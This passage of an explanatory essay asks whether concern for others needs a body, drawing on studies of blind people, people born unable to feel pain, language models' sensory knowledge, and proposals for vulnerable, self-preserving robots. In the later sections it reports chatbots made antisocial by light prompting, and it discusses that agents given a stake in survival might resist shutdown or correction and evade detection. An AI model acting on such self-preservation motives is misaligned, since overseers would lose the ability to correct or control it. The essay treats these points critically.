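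If concern for others depends on internal bodily signals, blind babies should develop ordinary concern, because they still feel hunger, warmth and the calm of being held. The prediction for people who are insensitive to pain depends on how much pain contributes compared with the other signals. Familial dysautonomia, an inherited neuropathy that disturbs the control of blood pressure and tears as well as pain, would provide a better test. If internal signals in general matter, people with this condition should show a larger reduction in concern than people with loss-of-function SCN9A mutations, who lose little besides pain and smell. Frequent illness in childhood would make the comparison hard to interpret.

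### A cue that labels a concept and then drops out

Another of Turner's critics argued that evolution had solved the problem many times by what he called proxy matching, in which genes supply a simple, roughly accurate detector. During a certain period of development, the detector marks whichever learned concept is active at the same time. Afterwards, the learned concept works without the detector.

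Imprinting in geese is the clearest example, and *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes how it might work. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. Each time it does, it trains a learning circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. The training then stops for good, and the gosling follows the particular goose that the circuit has learned to respond to, or a boot or a box if that was the first suitable object.

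One would expect such mistakes if the detector is crude and works only in a normal nursery. The critic explained empathy similarly. People show their feelings through facial expression, pupil size, blinking and tone of voice, and simple detectors for these signs could mark a child's developing concepts of other people's feelings. He thought the brain might also use its own emotional circuits as a cue.

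Turner replied that examples like imprinting rely on things an animal can sense directly, and he had never denied that innate mechanisms could respond to those. He asked what simple cue could pick out something as abstract as being cheated, and found every candidate he could think of implausible. His reply is less damaging to the idea that concern about suffering is innate, because a cry is a much better cue to suffering than anything is to cheating.

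Proxy matching could predict a worse outcome for blind children than Byrnes's account does, because three of the four cues on the critic's list are visual. If voices are enough for the labelling, blind children should be no different from sighted children. But if the labelling depends mainly on faces and has a time limit, blind children would have a lasting gap, as in early necessity. People who gain sight as adults could help to separate the two accounts. If the detectors survive without use, Byrnes would expect newly visible faces to start switching on the flag, whereas under proxy matching they would have no effect if the labelling had ended in childhood.

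| Account | What genes supply | Someone born blind | Someone born unable to feel pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place (the idea Turner rejects) | A circuit that checks where the concept of a person usually forms | A gap if the concept forms elsewhere, none if it forms in the usual place | No gap |
| Detectors and learned predictors (Byrnes) | Detectors for several senses, and circuits that learn from them | Ordinary concern, perhaps later | Concern, with a fainter response to injuries |
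| By-product | General learning from reward | Ordinary concern | Little response to injuries |
| Internal signals | Bodily states to seek or avoid | Ordinary concern | Ordinary concern, apart from whatever pain contributes |
| Proxy matching | A simple cue that labels a concept early in life | Ordinary concern if voice or touch can serve as the cue, otherwise a lasting gap | Ordinary concern if others' expressions serve as the cue |

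Nearly every account in the table allows for blind people caring about others, so evidence that they do doesn't show which account is right. Evidence from people who are insensitive to pain distinguishes the accounts better. Danziger's patients scored normally for general empathy but reacted less to filmed accidents, which fits Byrnes's account and the internal-signal account. It fits the by-product account less well, although that account could allow for what the patients had learned about injuries from hospital visits and their parents' alarm.

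### Body-shape preference in men born blind

A study of sexual attraction shows how hard it is to infer an inborn value from a missing sense. Men in Western countries tend to prefer women whose waist measures about 70% of their hips, and many researchers had attributed this to what men see, including pictures in the media. Johan Karremans, Willem Frankenhuis and Sander Arons tested men who had never seen a woman, using two mannequins with waist-to-hip ratios of 0.70 and 0.84.

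Nineteen men born blind felt the mannequins and rated their attractiveness from 1 to 10. Nineteen sighted men rated them by looking, and another nineteen by touch while blindfolded. *Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio* (Dolan, 2010) gives approximate average ratings. The effect sizes, in standard deviations, come from *Blind men prefer a low waist-to-hip ratio* (Cui, 2022), a set of seminar slides on the study.

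| Group | Ratio 0.70 | Ratio 0.84 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind from birth, by touch | 7 | 6.25 | 0.68 |
| Sighted, by looking | 8 | 6.5 | 1.33 |
| Sighted and blindfolded, by touch | 7.5 | 7 | 0.54 |

All three groups preferred the narrower waist. In their abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Eye of the Beholder* (2009), the researchers conclude that the preference can develop without any visual input. That follows from the blind men's ratings, unless the ratings were due to chance. According to Cui, the researchers left two blind men out of the analysis, and with the remaining seventeen, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.15 and 1.2.

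The researchers also suggested that seeing may have strengthened the preference in sighted men, but the figures give little support for this. The effect was largest in the men who looked at the mannequins, but they differed from the blind men both in having seen women all their lives and in using their eyes during the test. The blindfolded men had also seen women all their lives, and their preference was, if anything, weaker than the blind men's. It may simply be easier to compare two waists by sight than by touch. Cui also reports that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

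The researchers offered three explanations for the blind men's preference. Sighted friends and relatives may have told them what counts as attractive. The men may know that women usually have narrower waists than men, and so find the 0.70 figure more typically female and therefore more attractive. Or they may have an evolved predisposition. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the men were aged 27 to 72 and had spent decades hearing about women's figures and, in many cases, touching them. A predisposition need not involve an inborn concept of a waist. If a man has an inborn liking for some other female trait, such as a voice, he could come to like the body shape he keeps encountering with it, much as in proxy matching.

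Research on infants does not settle the matter. *Infants Prefer Female Body Phenotypes* notes that two earlier studies of infants and children suggested that adult preferences about waists and hips appear around sexual maturity. Genes could be responsible, since they change the body's drives at puberty, but teenagers also begin to talk about one another's bodies around then.

A preference shown in a test may also have little effect on real choices. *The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences* (Scheller, Matorres and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which men born blind attached less importance to a partner's physical attractiveness than sighted men did. Another study it cites found that blind people considered touch the least important sense for judging a partner. A blind man who compares two mannequins by touch may consistently pick the same one, yet hardly think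 about waists when he chooses a wife. There could be a similar gap between the concern for others that people express when asked and the weight they give it in their lives.

Comparing blind men across cultures could help separate the explanations. Dolan reports that men of the Matsigenka, a fairly isolated people in south-eastern Peru, did not prefer a waist-to-hip ratio as low as 0.7. If blind men learn their preference from what the people around them say, those who grow up in such a community should share its preference. If the preference comes from genes and needs no local instruction, blind men in Peru and the Netherlands should have more similar preferences than sighted men in the same two communities.

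## Learning about unfelt experience from language

The blind men who preferred a narrower waist may have picked up that preference from what sighted people told them. Philosophers have long argued over how much people can learn from language about an experience they have never had. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone born blind might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but take "yellow" to mean how the petals feel.

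### Animals that blind people have never seen

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted 30 animals, named on cards in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. They also ranked animals by size and height, picked the odd one out of three by shape, and said whether animals had skin, fur, feathers or scales.

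If blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. To measure how easy each feature was to describe, the researchers asked the sighted participants to label their piles and calculated how often two randomly chosen words for the same animal would match.

| Feature | Chance that two sighted people's words match | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting |
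|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |

Contrary to the prediction, the two groups agreed least about colour, the feature that sighted people described most easily. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, but blind participants did not.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. Asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, because the other two are birds, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have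 scales, while most sighted participants said skin because the scales are so fine.

The case against learning from descriptions is weaker than the table suggests. The labels show how easily people can describe an animal's colour, not how often they do, and adults rarely tell each other that polar bears are white. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. They also could not rule out Locke's explanation, that a blind person understands "round" from having felt round things but has had no comparable experience of "white".

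Individuals also made many errors that the averages don't show. The blind group's average ranking of animals by size was nearly the same as the sighted group's. But the typical blind participant gave only about half the animals the same rank as a separate sighted sample did, compared with four fifths for the typical sighted participant.

### Understanding how colour works

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted people what colour an object was, why it was that colour, and how likely two such objects were to be the same colour. The groups often disagreed on the first question but gave very similar answers to the other two. One blind participant thought that polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and keep warm (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand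 Color*, 2022). The groups also gave similar answers about imaginary objects on a remote island, which nobody could have heard described.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the sighted participants in this line of research called bananas yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. Yet both groups thought that two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, since colour is part of how a stop sign works. The blind participants often understood how colour works without knowing arbitrary facts about it, which is the opposite of what Locke expected.

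Hauptman and colleagues tested this understanding by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured things were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to things that benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy-tale book, than to things that do not, such as an instruction manual, and by about the same margin. Sighted people often referred to books they owned, while one blind participant reasoned that fairy-tale books are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention". Seeing things does add something, since blind people's estimates agreed with those of a sighted reference group somewhat less well than other sighted people's did (an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.72).

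Blind adults also have a good idea of what a sighted person can notice. In another experiment, 20 adults born blind and 40 sighted adults heard about someone looking at another person from various distances and for different lengths of time. They rated how likely the onlooker was to notice features such as a hat or the person's eye colour. The same mathematical model fitted both groups' ratings well, though blind adults gave less weight to distance and size. This knowledge is useful socially, for example when a blind woman wonders whether a colleague across the room could tell that she had been crying.

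### How word statistics carry sensory facts

Language can convey facts about appearance that nobody states. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* explains the principle, known as the distributional hypothesis, with the words "whale" and "dolphin". Both often occur near "ocean" and "sea" and rarely near "balcony", so a learner can tell that they mean similar things.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could teach someone about skin. Suppose that in some collection of texts, three animals appear near three other words this many times:

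| Animal | Near "ocean" | Near "swim" | Near "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Narwhal | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fox | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row gives the coordinates of a point, and the cosine of the angle between two points, measured from the origin, shows how similar the words' contexts are. Here it ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions). For the dolphin and the narwhal, it is (8 × 4 + 6 × 2) divided by (10 × 4.47), or 0.98. For the narwhal and the fox, it is 0.05. If the texts say that dolphins have smooth skin, a learner that extends facts to the most similar words will conclude that narwhals do too, even if no sentence mentions a narwhal's skin.

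People can learn what things look like from language only if things that are talked about in similar ways also tend to look similar. *Distributional Learning of Appearance* reports that the two kinds of similarity correlate closely enough for a learner to work out roughly what something looks like. This may be how many people can pick out an adze from a set of pictures without ever having been shown one. The result shows that such learning is possible, but not that children do it.

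A learner of this kind would make some of the same mistakes as the blind participants, such as saying that hippos have fur because people talk about them alongside other land mammals. It is therefore hard to tell from the answers alone whether someone inferred an animal's features from the kind of animal it is or absorbed a statistical pattern. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* points out that simple statistical models have no procedure for drawing inferences but can still learn things that a person would infer.

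Language also passes on links between the senses. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, report that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives, such as red with hot, much as sighted people do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Words may therefore be enough to create this association, and sight may strengthen it.

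### Language models as a test case

A language model trained only on text should show how much can be learned from words alone. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's ratings. Seven of the rated features, such as pleasantness and size, did not refer directly to the body. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a thing by smell, and five concerned movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg.

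People disagree about such ratings too, so the researchers used the agreement between two people as their standard. The table shows the number of features on which each model matched a person about as well as another person would.

| Model | Features not tied to the body (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
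| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models' ratings matched people's least well for movement, perhaps because people seldom describe how they move. GPT-4 did much better than the other models. Its ratings for interoception, the sense closest to hunger and pain, agreed with one person's almost as well as a second person's did, while GPT-3.5's were far off.

The people reported their own experience of each word, while the models estimated what people would report. The researchers first asked the models how much they experienced each word, but got replies that a model has no biological body and cannot sense or move. They then asked how much "human beings" experience it. A good match shows that a model has information about human experience, but does not show whether the model has any experience itself.

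Xu and colleagues also concluded that training on images helps. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features most closely linked to vision, and Gemini showed a weaker version of the same pattern compared with PaLM. But the models in each pair probably differed in more than image training, and it is unclear whether GPT-4 was trained on images. Xu and colleagues count the version they tested in May and June 2023 as trained on images, while Hauptman and colleagues describe a version from June 2023 as trained only on text. If both versions were trained only on text, something other than images improved GPT-4's visual ratings.

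### What newer tests add

The ratings by Xu and colleagues come mostly from 2023 models, which are now several generations old. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed much like GPT-4. More recent research suggests that the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers look for it:

- *Words that make SENSE* (2026) predicts sensory ratings from the numbers with which a model represents words, and compares the predictions for made-up words with people's choices. The two correlated for hearing (0.69), sight (0.56) and taste (0.54), but not reliably for smell (0.18) or actions of the mouth (−0.14).
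- *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings.
- In tests of 21 newer models, the models came much closer to people when they rated abstract concepts on set scales than when they had to list the concepts' properties themselves.

The improvement from extra training suggests that a few thousand examples can draw out or reorganise much of what a model already has. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) similarly argues that a model with weak sensory representations in one test may be capable of better ones when prompted differently. The improvement from training does not show that text alone was enough, because the ratings came from people with bodies.

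None of these studies repeats the full set of ratings on the newest models trained on images, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. Smell and some kinds of movement still seem hardest to learn from text.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Colour is the fairest point of comparison between a blind adult and a language model, because a blind person can't perceive anything like it through another sense. She can learn about almost everything else through her other senses as well as through language. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people to represent animals, but as many to represent objects they can handle. To represent a banana, for example, people in both groups might start by miming peeling it. Even colour words connect to things a blind person has felt, since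 a blind woman who hears that red is hot has felt heat.

A text-only model has no such connections. *Language writ large* takes this to mean that such models completely lack the link people have between words and things in the world, and tries to explain their coherent answers by regularities in language itself. By contrast, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that researchers also disagree about how much this link matters in people, so they should look for measurable differences.

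Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 calls aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, which are the kind of arbitrary facts that blind people often lack. GPT-4 also had far more text to learn from. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the training text of GPT-3, an earlier model. A blind adult has a few decades of conversation and reading, and cannot memorise the colour of everything, so she has more need to work out why things look as they do.

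GPT-4's estimates of how colourful things are correlated with those of both blind and sighted people (about 0.5 on average with each group), but some were far off, such as the number of colours in scrapbooking tape. It also explained one of its answers about manuals by writing "Most I've seen", although according to Hauptman it had never received an image. A model can write as if it had seen things because people who had seen them wrote its training text, so its wording is not reliable evidence of what it has experienced. The same caution applies to the answers in which models said they had no body.

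A blind girl also learns words from people who respond to her. Her friends laugh and correct her when she says that hippos are furry. Deaf children who learn a language late have such people around them but miss much of what they say. A text-only model at first learns words without anyone to share them with.

The closest human comparison for pain is Danziger's patients, who underestimated other people's pain mainly in accidents where they could not hear the victim. Research on blind people suggests another mistake. Someone who has never felt pain might reason that worse injuries hurt more, and so expect a deep burn to hurt more than a shallow one. But a deep burn can hurt less because it can destroy the nerve endings, and the person would have to learn that as a separate fact, as a blind person has to learn the colour of a banana.

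Danziger's patients still knew from other kinds of suffering what it is like to want something to stop. A text-only model could learn the fact about burns from descriptions, and could use them to estimate the pain of a drilled tooth better than any of these patients. None of these tests measures what someone does with such knowledge, or whether they care that another person is in pain.

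## What the cases show about an AI without a body

A language model can learn from text that having a tooth drilled is agony, but that doesn't settle whether it could ever have anything like concern for the patient. One hopeful argument from the findings about people with atypical embodiment is that if a woman can grow up kind without being able to see or feel pain, perhaps an AI can have decent values without a body. Several neuroscientists and roboticists argue instead that nothing can really care about others unless it has a body of its own to lose.

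### The argument from missing senses

The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people who have lacked a bodily channel since birth develop empathy and moral values.
2. A disembodied AI, which has no body of its own to protect, feed or move, also lacks such channels.
3. If lacking such channels doesn't prevent human-like values in people, it doesn't prevent them in an AI.
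4. So the lack of a body doesn't prevent an AI from having human-like values.

Most of what researchers have measured fits the first premise. Danziger's patients recognised pain in faces and scored normally on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, and the older blind teenagers in Tehran did at least as well as sighted ones on a test of moral reasoning. But these studies collected ratings and answers and did not observe conduct. Nobody seems to have studied how people born unable to feel pain treat an injured friend, and the deaf children whom Hao and Wu observed reasoned about morality as well as hearing children but shared less. The evidence for the premise is therefore fairly strong if "moral values" means good answers to moral questions, but if it means conduct, the evidence is mostly everyday acquaintance with blind and deaf people.

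The second premise is true, but it doesn't distinguish between lacking one channel and lacking all of them. A person can live without one kidney but not without both, and a surgeon who had only ever removed one per patient could not infer from their good health what would happen if she removed the other. In the three-channel example, each further loss did more damage than the one before. The table lists what each group of people still has, and what a language model trained only on text has.

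| What remains | Born blind | Born unable to feel pain | Möbius syndrome | Text-only language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort of being held | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Relief from pain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hunger, thirst and tiredness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A body that can be injured and die | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human brain with its inborn drives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
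| People who look after them from birth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other people's words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and far more of them |

The table also shows why the third premise fails. The premise assumes that the AI also has whatever lets a blind child develop concern, but the two share only one row. The human cases show that a child who has everything else on the list can develop concern without sight, but they give no information about a system that lacks almost all of those things.

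The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that having felt pain may not be necessary for knowing that another being is in pain. A single human exception would refute the claim that it is necessary for all minds, human or artificial, and Danziger's patients come close to being one. Turner's use of blindness was also safer than the hopeful argument because he drew conclusions only about how human brains form values.

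### Where a language model's values come from

According to AI Horizons Institute's *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper*, developers train a language model in three stages. First, they train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, typically from across the internet and including a good deal of toxic material. Then they train it on example dialogues written by people, which turns it into an assistant. Finally, people rank its responses, and the developers use the rankings to make its answers more like the preferred ones.

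The rankings act as a reward, but the model has no innate social reward for them to build on. The white paper contrasts this with infants, who are predisposed to imitate other people and to pay special attention to faces, speech and emotions. Before anyone ranks its answers, the model has been trained on text that includes millions of descriptions of babies who settle when someone picks them up.

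This doesn't show that a model's values are shallow, since people also learn some of their values from words. Mélanie de Salignac, for example, learned modesty from what her mother told her. But she was already attached to her mother by then, and nobody knows how much that attachment contributed to the lesson's effect on her.

These systems can learn a rule and still break it. In an interview with Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California, describes a model that began making racist remarks and talking about killing humans after someone told it that the capital of Germany is Paris. The error had nothing to do with race or violence. The model's training data presumably included many statements that racism is wrong, and it could probably have repeated them if asked.

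Lulla has also found that a little prompting is enough to make publicly released chatbots adopt antisocial personalities. When she prompted them to be very kind, they became "just kind of neutral". She said this in an interview and gave no figures for how often either happens. A chatbot that plays a villain on request may also be following another rule it has learned, to do what the user asks. Still, the example is a good reason not to judge a model's values by the moral opinions it can state.

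### Machines with something to lose

The opposite argument starts from motivation. Living things die unless they keep their temperature, energy and fluids within certain limits, which they do through a process called homeostasis. On this view, things matter to an animal because they help or threaten this process, and its concern for others grows out of its concern for itself. An AI with nothing to keep in balance could describe concern perfectly but would have no reason to act on it.

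Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, which is to preserve itself. Drawing on work with robots made of soft materials, they propose machines that regulate their own condition. Such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would motivate it and let it evaluate its own behaviour. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their view that today's robots are not designed to represent their own internal state in a way that would let them experience it.

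Crable describes how this might work in software. Programmers would use certain internal variables to represent the AI's "integrity" or "health", and the AI would try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But the programmers would have to decide which actions count as undesired. If an AI avoids lying because its programmers made lying lower its health score, it got that value from them, and they could have penalised lying directly.

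People who lack concern for others are a bigger problem for the argument. Crable's article compares AI with sociopaths, who feel little or no concern for other people's pain, but notes that sociopaths do fear consequences for themselves. So a sociopath has a vulnerable body, wants to protect it, and still doesn't care about others' pain. Having something to lose is therefore not enough to produce concern, although it could be necessary.

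Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, address this by calling for AI with empathy as well as vulnerability. They argue that current work on artificial empathy deals with recognising feelings and responding suitably, and that it promotes sociopathic behaviour because it overlooks feeling itself. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

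Danziger's patients don't contradict this. They scored normally for emotional empathy in general and knew fear, grief and loneliness, so they are not examples of understanding without feeling. They show that a person can feel for someone in pain without having felt pain herself. They are also consistent with Man and Damasio's view, since hunger, thirst and fear would still have kept the patients' own condition important to them. But we would expect much the same evidence if concern had nothing to do with homeostasis.

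Möbius syndrome supports part of the 2023 argument. Facial expression is a poor guide to concern, since the girl who breaks a classmate's model feels terrible without showing it on her face, and a robot with a well-designed sympathetic smile may feel nothing. But the argument also assumes that an agent without shared feeling will behave like a sociopath. The experienced nurse who no longer winces but still comes quickly is a reason to doubt this, although her concern may depend on feelings she had as a student, and we have no example of a nurse who never had them.

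### Concern built from artificial pain

Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind*, proposes to start from pain itself. His working hypothesis has five steps:

1. Engineers build a nervous system for pain into a robot.
2. The robot develops a mirror system, so that it may feel pain when it observes pain in others.
3. Several forms of empathy develop from this sharing, from simple emotional contagion to compassion.
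4. A basic form of morality emerges.
5. The robot can be a moral agent, and people owe it moral consideration in return.

Asada's team has built a small part of the first step. Their sensor is a cylinder of silicone rubber with an iron-filled disk inside, placed over four flat coils. A touch moves the disk, which changes the electrical properties of the coils. A hammer blow produces a sharper signal than a rub, so the two can be distinguished. This does not show that the robot minds the blow. Damasio compares a robot with touch and pain sensors to one that smiles when someone talks to it. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada presents no empirical evidence for either of the first two steps. Asada calls his proposal a hypothesis and says that for now the generation of moral behaviour is "a story of fantasy".

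If the hypothesis means that empathy has to be built from one's own pain, Danziger's patients refute it, because they developed empathy without ordinary pain. Asada says only that a nervous system for pain is a "key component" of a robot's mind, which allows a weaker reading. In his design, a robot that sees someone hurt recalls a similar experience of its own and acts to reduce the person's pain. Danziger's patients had no such memories, and they underestimated the pain of people who fell without crying out. So artificial pain might help a robot in roughly the cases where those patients did worst, if it were similar enough to human pain to be a guide to it.

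The first step also depends on a doubtful model of pain. Asada bases his design on the pain matrix, which responded normally in Salomons and colleagues' two pain-free participants. Engineers could therefore reproduce the matrix's activity without producing pain.

The second step needs a mirror system that links what the robot does to what it sees others do. Vannuscorps and colleagues tested eleven people with Möbius syndrome, who are born with a paralysed face, and two of them read expressions normally, so this link can't be the only way to read other people. It may still help, judging by Sessa and colleagues' figures.

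Even if all this worked, sharing others' pain might not lead the robot to help them. In Asada's scheme, the robot learns to "avoid or reduce" the pain of others. A robot that acts only to stop its own shared pain could turn its camera away.

### Long-sighted self-interest

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give the most developed recent version of the argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They try to derive concern for others from the facts that a body is part of the world and can be damaged by it, and that some states, above all death, cannot be undone.

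They argue that an agent in this position will do best by keeping its options open. They measure this with empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions can influence the range of future states. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3. If a wheel jams and it can reach only two, it has 1. A wrecked robot ends in the same state whatever it tries, so it has 0. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long period will therefore avoid death without anyone telling it to.

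Other agents can widen or narrow these options. A colleague who can lift the robot over a step might give it access to eight more rooms, raising its empowerment from 3 to 4, so the robot has an interest in keeping the colleague in working order. The paper also argues that an agent in an uncertain world has no fixed boundary between itself and everything else. It may come to treat whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of the self it looks after.

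This account explains cooperation between capable partners better than it explains care. The paper opens with the prospect of robots in eldercare. A man with advanced dementia doesn't reliably coordinate with anyone, and he doesn't give the robot access to any more rooms. On the empowerment measure alone, the robot would do better to spend its time elsewhere. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that daily contact will lead the robot to include him in its sense of self, but on their account reliability and coordination extend the self, and he has little of either.

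They also acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. The second claim is hard to accept without evidence, since people share one another's vulnerability and still fight over who is in charge. Crable, in an article sympathetic to Damasio's proposal, also warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection. Giving it a stake in its own survival would presumably strengthen that motive.

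The human cases cannot show whether concern needs a vulnerable body, because every human being has had one. People who cannot feel pain can still be injured or killed, and are in more danger of it than most people. Blind people and people with Möbius syndrome are as mortal as anyone.

### What made simulated agents share

Simulations can vary what human cases cannot. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Their simplest set-up imitates an experiment by de Waal in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food. It has two agents, a Possessor that has food and a Partner that cannot reach any:

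- Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with a 10% chance at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food.
- At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy high.
- Each energy state has a "drive", a number for how far it is from the ideal. By the paper's formula, this is about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low energy. The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive.

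In some versions the Possessor's drive also included half of the Partner's, which the researchers call affective empathy. In others it could see the Partner's energy but had no reward for changing it, which they call cognitive empathy. The effect can be worked out for a Possessor with high energy and a Partner with low energy:

| What counts towards the Possessor's drive | Drive now | Expected drive after eating | Expected drive after passing |
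|---|---|---|---|
| Its own energy only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own energy plus half the Partner's drive | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

If only its own energy counts, the Possessor does worse by passing the food, because it takes a 10% risk of going hungry and gets nothing in return. Seeing that the Partner is starving doesn't change this. If half of the Partner's drive also counts, passing the food is clearly better. The trained agents with affective empathy learned to share, and those with cognitive empathy alone did not.

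The same happened in a larger version, in which the Possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions. A run ended when either agent's energy went too far from its ideal level. With cognitive empathy alone, the Possessor did not learn to help and the runs stayed short, but it did learn with affective empathy. An agent with affective empathy alone couldn't see when the Partner was hungry, and seems to have fed it indiscriminately.

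In their 2025 paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result as support for their account, but it also counts against part of it, because concern did not emerge from vulnerability. The agents had bodies to maintain and could see another's need, and they still didn't help until the researchers wrote the Partner's welfare into their reward. The researchers did not test agents rewarded only for the Partner's welfare, so the experiment can't show whether having a body to maintain contributed to the sharing.

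A defender of the 2025 account could fairly say that the simplest set-up doesn't test its main claim, because a well-fed Possessor got no reward for staying alive. The run ended if the Partner stayed hungry for ten steps in a row, but the Possessor lost no reward when this happened, so it had no reason to look ahead. Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe a simulated agent that keeps as many paths open as possible. It gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move more, though nobody had given it the goal of helping. It did this when its representation included the pet's states, and if those states also counted in what it was maximising, this was a form of coupling.

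Yoshida and Man then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned which of its own expressions went with which energy levels, and used this to infer the Partner's energy from its expression. In the row of five positions, both agents survived for about 350 steps on average when the Possessor had only cognitive empathy. A Partner that started at the ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Possessor was probably hardly feeding it. The agents survived for about 2,100 steps when the Partner's inferred energy counted towards the Possessor's drive, and for 2,600 to 2,800 with both kinds of empathy.

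This is a working example of the simulation account. The method depended on both agents turning energy into expression in exactly the same way. People with Möbius syndrome have no facial expressions of their own to learn from, so those who read faces well must have learned in some other way, perhaps by noticing what others do after they frown.

### Outside the human range

Byrnes, whose account of compassion starts from inborn drives, has considered what would happen if engineers copied those drives into an AI that learned as a brain does. In his argument, last revised in January 2026, the AI's values would come from suitable social drives combined with suitable experience, as he thinks people's values do. He finds this route promising partly because it sometimes works in humans.

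He distinguishes two ways of arguing that such an AI would be safe. The easy way would be to show that the AI is within the human range in every respect, so that whatever holds for people holds for it. The hard way would be to work out exactly how inborn drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and then use that theory to predict what a particular design would become. Byrnes thinks the easy way is closed, because the AI will almost certainly be outside the human range in at least some respects:

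- It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community.
- Engineers will probably copy the drives imperfectly. Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour.
- It might be far more intelligent than any person, for example because it had ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain could hold. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good character, and would hesitate to extend one that far if he did.

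Engineers would probably also change the drives on purpose. Byrnes now believes that compassion and pleasure in other people's misfortune depend on separable circuits, so designers could strengthen the first and weaken the second. He expects side effects, and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Any such change would make the AI less like any human, including the people whose good behaviour was the reason for copying human drives.

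It is hard to infer from the human cases whether an AI would be safe. Blind people and people who feel no pain show that the human range is wider than it appears from typical people, and that concern for others survives in some unexpected cases. But these people are unusual in only one or two respects. An AI with drives copied from humans would differ in many respects at once, and losses that each do little harm alone can do a great deal together.

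The cases are more useful for designing an AI from a theory of how drives and experience combine. Such a theory has to predict what happens when one drive is missing and everything else is in place, and people whose SCN9A mutations prevent them from feeling pain come close to that condition. A theory that predicts they will be indifferent to others is wrong and shouldn't guide the design. Predicting their fainter response to silent injuries would be a modest point in a theory's favor.

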